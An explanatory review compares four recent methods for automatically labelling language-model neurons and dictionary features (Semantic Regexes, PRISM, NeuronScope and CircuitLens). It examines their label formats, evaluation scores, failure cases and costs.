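A reader of the label "charge" can't tell whether it refers to the word or the idea, or whether other words have to come before it. Between June 2025 and January 2026, four research groups published methods that could help, by changing either the form of the label or the evidence behind it. Only semantic regexes have separate notation for a token and its context. CircuitLens is better at finding the context. PRISM and NeuronScope write several labels for one unit, which suits polysemantic neurons but can present one token as having several meanings.

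### Labels written as search patterns

A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that programmers use to search text. *Semantic Regexes* extends the idea to meaning, with three basic components and a way to restrict them to a context:

| Component | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | An exact string | `[:symbol charge:]` matches "charge" |
| Lexeme | A word in all its forms | `[:lexeme charge:]` also matches "charges" and "charged" |
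| Field | Words and phrases with a related meaning | `[:field accusing someone of a crime:]` matches "indict" |
| Context | Another component, but only in a certain kind of text | `@{:context criminal law:}([:symbol charge:])` matches "charge" in a court report |

Components can appear in sequence or as alternatives separated by a vertical bar, and a question mark makes a component optional. The researchers surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added components until they could describe every feature they had examined.

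Suppose an explainer is given only court reports in which the invented feature fires on "charge". The prime-token reading is `[:symbol charge:]`, and the semantic-pattern reading is `[:field accusing someone of a crime:]`. The last row of the table gives a third reading, for a token-in-context feature. The notation shows how to test these readings, since the sentence about the phone matches only the prime-token expression and "indict" matches only the semantic-pattern expression.

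A sequence can specify words that must come before the token. For the drinks feature that Ronge and colleagues studied, one could write `([:symbol cup of:]|[:symbol drank:])[:field something someone drinks:]`.

The explainer still has to choose the right expression using only the feature's ten top-activating examples, and all three readings of "charge" would fit those equally well. The notation makes a wrong choice easier to notice, but not less likely.

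GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored the labels, for 100 features per layer from one GPT-2 Small dictionary and two for Gemma 2 2B. *Semantic Regexes* compares them with single labels from the two older prompt formats. The ranges below are the averages for the three dictionaries:

| Score | Columns of numbers | Marked text | Semantic regex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.25–0.45 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.47–0.68 |
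| Detection | 0.77–0.79 | 0.85–0.86 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.77–0.83 |
| Purity | 0.69–0.71 | 0.75–0.78 | 0.58–0.66 |

Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the label activate the feature more than random texts do. Purity measures whether the feature's activation singles out the texts that match the label. The paper concludes that semantic regexes are as accurate as natural language, but only the clarity scores clearly support this. On the other three measures, labels from marked text scored higher for every dictionary.

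Part of the gap may come from the scorer, which had to learn the notation from a short description and sometimes misread it. But the gap remained when a stronger model, GPT-4o, filled both roles. Purity for a sample of GPT-2 features was then 0.74 for semantic regexes and 0.86 for marked text.

Semantic regexes are also more consistent. Given five different samples of a feature's examples, the explainer wrote identical semantic regexes 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the number format and never for marked text. For nine of the 12 features in the user study, participants were as good or better with semantic regexes at telling what would activate the feature from what wouldn't. For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", every participant who saw `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their examples, while one who saw the English label took it to mean any time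 in the evening and left "p.m." out.

The expressions can also be too short. `[:field musician:]` describes a feature that fires on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but a reader would wrongly expect the feature to fire on "guitarist". The language doesn't specify whether a symbol is case-sensitive. For badly mixed features, the explainer produced long lists of alternatives, including "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then", with "syntax" as their context.

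### Several labels from groups of texts

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* drops the assumption that one label is enough. Its method has four steps:

1. Run 512-token excerpts from a web corpus through the model, and calculate the feature's mean activation over each excerpt.
2. Take 1,000 excerpts spread across the top 1% of these means.
3. Convert each excerpt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sort the embeddings into five clusters.
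4. Give Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 strongest excerpts from each cluster, with the most active tokens in square brackets, and have it describe what they share.

Using the mean already favours topics over single words. An excerpt where a feature fires once at 10 has a mean of 0.02, while one where it fires ten times at 5 has a mean of 0.1. The second excerpt is more likely to be about a topic related to the feature.

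The prompt also steers Gemini towards topics. It instructs Gemini to pay attention to the bracketed tokens and their contexts, but to give "overarching concepts" without listing them or quoting any word from the texts. An explainer that follows these rules can't write a prime-token label, even when one would be correct.

To score a label, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared them with 1,000 ordinary ones. The score is the chance that a text of the first kind has a higher mean activation than one of the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table shows the results for about 60 neurons or features per model. The single labels are OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and those of Gur-Arieh and colleagues for the rest:

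| Units | Single label | Average of PRISM's five | Best of PRISM's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column makes PRISM look better than it is, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt even if all of them are poor. In the paper's control, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons. The average was 0.52, but the best of five was 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single labels.

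Clustering may still help to produce one good label, since the best of the five labels scored 0.85, well above their average of 0.65. But a single label written from all the excerpts scored 0.75, which is also above that average. With more clusters, the best label's score rose and the average fell. For SAE features, which training has already partly separated, five labels had no advantage over one. These scores also don't show whether the five labels together cover everything that activates a feature.

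### Splitting the explanation instead of the texts

*NeuronScope* also produces several labels, but it divides up the explainer's draft explanations instead of the activating texts. GPT-4o writes drafts from the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits the drafts into sentences that each state one condition. An embedding model groups sentences with similar meanings, and the most central sentence in each group becomes a label. GPT-4o then revises each label for up to five rounds, writing eight new candidates per round. The method keeps the candidate that scores best in simulation, the correlation test described earlier.

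This arrangement leaves room for token labels, because a sentence that names a token can form part of its own group. The neuron that *NeuronScope* describes as responding to "Rolla" has three labels in all:

- the token "Rolla" anywhere in a text
- towns known for particular institutions or events
- any town or city in the world, in any language

Each label includes the one before it, so the three aren't separate meanings. The paper also prints the single label from Choi and colleagues' method, which is a list of eight American towns, including Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, with a note that a university often appears nearby. "American university towns" might therefore be better than any of the three. Running "Corvallis" and "Paris" through the model would help decide. If the neuron fires on Corvallis but not Paris, the first label is too narrow and the third too broad.

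Other labels in the same table combine a token with its context. According to one, a neuron fires on "common" when the word describes features that several things share. Another covers "combo" only for the pairing of "rabadon" and "void staff", two items from a video game. That context is so narrow that it probably comes from one or two of the example texts.

Because the method works from drafts, a mistake in a draft can remain in the final labels. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, the first of three drafts is about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final labels mentions calculation. One final label is about plus signs in Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, although no draft mentions Git. Another describes oddly placed double curly braces. The method appears to use double curly braces to mark active tokens, so the explainer seems to have treated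 these marks as part of the text, and the revisions didn't correct the mistake.

There is less evidence for NeuronScope than for the other methods. The only scores compare it with a version of itself that skips the revisions. Across three models, revising raised the average correlation from 0.33–0.60 to 0.39–0.66, depending on the layer. NeuronScope uses the same kind of score to select labels during revision, so some of the gain could come from picking whichever of up to 40 candidates scored highest by chance. The comparison with Choi and colleagues' labels covers five neurons and has no scores.

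### Tracing what made the feature fire

A feature can be most active on one token because of an earlier one. In "cup of coffee", for example, it may be active on "coffee" because of "cup". CircuitLens, one of two methods in *Circuit Insights*, calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the activation. It works on transcoders, which are dictionaries that approximate a layer's computation.

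If a feature fires at token t, the contribution of an earlier token s through attention head h is

αₕ(t, s) × (Wₕᵀ wᵢ) · rₛ

Here αₕ(t, s) is the head's attention from t to s, and rₛ is the model's internal representation of s. The matrix Wₕ describes what the head copies, and wᵢ is the pattern that the feature's encoder detects. Suppose a head gives "cup" an attention score of 0.6, and the second part of the formula, the match, is 8. "Cup" then contributes 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. If "the" has an attention score of 0.2 and a match of 1, it contributes 0.2.

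The method keeps the active tokens and any earlier ones with unusually large contributions, and hides the rest. An explainer would receive something like "cup [...] coffee" instead of a whole paragraph about a café. Under the prompt, which is almost the opposite of PRISM's, the explainer is to treat the fragments as raw strings, count repeated words, letters and punctuation, and only then consider meaning. If one token dominates, the explainer should answer with exactly that token.

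Before this step, CircuitLens clusters the texts by what caused the firing. For each text, it records which earlier features and attention heads contributed. The similarity of two texts is the number of contributors they share divided by the number of distinct contributors across both. If each text has four contributors and they share three, the similarity is 3/5. The explainer labels each cluster separately and then combines the labels into one sentence.

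One feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the names of many kinds of things, and its top texts have no obvious theme. The traced tokens showed that each thing had either come up earlier in the text or followed a word such as "the", "this", "former" or "latter". A list of the feature's most active tokens would not have revealed this pattern.

CircuitLens can also trace which of the model's next tokens a feature influenced. In medical passages, a layer 21 feature fires on "and", "our", "in" and "the", and helps the model name body parts, such as "knee" after "flexion in". A prime-token label would be useless for this feature, and a label about medicine would omit that it helps the model name body parts.

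The researchers scored the labels on ten layers of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with single labels written from top examples. Averaged over the layers, the scores were:

| Labels | Text used | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From top examples | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| CircuitLens, strongest activations | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens, all levels of activation | 24 million tokens | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

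Responsiveness measures whether the feature fires more strongly on natural texts that fit the label than on random ones. With the same text, CircuitLens did better than the baseline, mainly on clarity. The prompt changed along with the evidence, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from tracing. With less text and a wider range of activations, CircuitLens did worse than the baseline on all three measures, and it isn't clear which change was responsible.

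It also does poorly in layer 12, where the paper describes most features as extremely dependent on context. Even the better version's clarity there was only 0.27, compared with 0.17 for labels from top examples.

### Can clustering create the meanings it finds?

A feature might fire on "charge" in any context. PRISM clusters whole excerpts by meaning, so it would probably separate court reports, phone reviews and hotel bills. Gemini, which may not quote the word, might label these clusters "criminal cases", "electronics" and "fees". Each label would fit its cluster, but together they would make a feature for one token look polysemantic. They might also score well, because texts written about those subjects would often contain "charge".

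This may have happened to a feature in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Three of its labels, with their scores, are:

- financial institutions, people's names and terms for medical scans (0.58)
- a person's name containing "ib" (0.89)
- International Business Machines and cystic fibrosis (0.99)

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* presents this feature as an example of multiple meaningful patterns, but it seems at least as likely that the feature responds to the letters "ib". Those letters appear in the second label and in both "IBM" and "fibrosis", whose meanings have little in common. The feature's highest-scoring label gives the least indication of the letters.

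As a partial safeguard, PRISM measures how similar a feature's five labels are and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity. One Gemma feature correctly gets a high similarity score because its labels all refer to time. But the measure compares meanings, so it can't detect that "IBM" and "fibrosis" both contain the letters "ib".

Grouping texts by cause avoids this mistake. If "charge" alone makes a feature fire, the court report and the phone review should have mostly the same contributors. CircuitLens found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in layer 0, where most features respond to single tokens. But it can still split a feature's texts too finely. At the paper's usual setting, it divided the texts for a colour feature into white clothing and green or black containers, and left out a grey mouse and some white flowers. A looser setting put them all in one cluster.

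Clustering is still useful for units that really are polysemantic. In the paper's examples, labels written from top examples usually describe only the most common pattern, and semantic regexes for such features can become unreadable. An easy precaution is to list the most active tokens in each cluster before labelling any. If the same string comes first in every list, a label that names the string is probably better than five topic labels.

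### Cost and mechanical checks

The methods report their costs in different units:

| Method | Reported cost | What a program could check without a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic regexes | About $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o-mini | Symbols and most lexemes |
| PRISM | About 9 minutes on one GPU per feature | Almost nothing |
| NeuronScope | Up to 40 scored candidates per label | Labels that name a token |
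| CircuitLens | About 29 seconds on one GPU per feature, plus 5 hours of shared preparation | Whether the traced tokens matter |

At these rates, labelling the 24,576 features of one GPT-2 dictionary would cost about $5 with semantic regexes, not including collecting the activations, which *Semantic Regexes* gets from Neuronpedia. On one GPU, labelling as many features would take about eight days with CircuitLens, or about three weeks if it traces 15 new output tokens, and 154 days with PRISM. NeuronScope doesn't report a total, but a neuron with five labels could need 200 scored candidates.

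A label is easier to trust when a program can test it. If `[:symbol charge:]` is correct, the feature should fire wherever the string occurs, so one can search for the string and count how often the feature doesn't fire. Fields and contexts still need a judge, because a simple search can't determine whether a text is about criminal law. *Semantic Regexes* uses a language model to judge every kind of component, even symbols that a string search could test. With CircuitLens, one could replace a traced token, for example changing "cup" to "photo", and see whether the feature stops firing. This would be a useful addition because the formula treats the attention scores as fixed and doesn't predict how replacing a token would change them.

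WeightLens, the other method in *Circuit Insights*, does include a mechanical check. It uses the model's weights to find tokens that should activate a feature, runs each one through the model alone, and keeps those that activate the feature. At least one token passed for 58.8% of the GPT-2 Small features, 32.7% of the Gemma 2 2B features and 25.4% of the Llama 3.2 1B features.

Checking tokens by running them alone can also remove words that need context. One Gemma feature in layer 3 has the Neuronpedia label "snippets of python code using matplotlib", a library for drawing charts. The token "receptor" passed the check, and many of the feature's top texts do contain it. "Plots" and "plotted" failed, although the feature also fires on plotting code. WeightLens therefore kept "receptor" but lost the plotting context, which the Neuronpedia label describes without mentioning "receptor".
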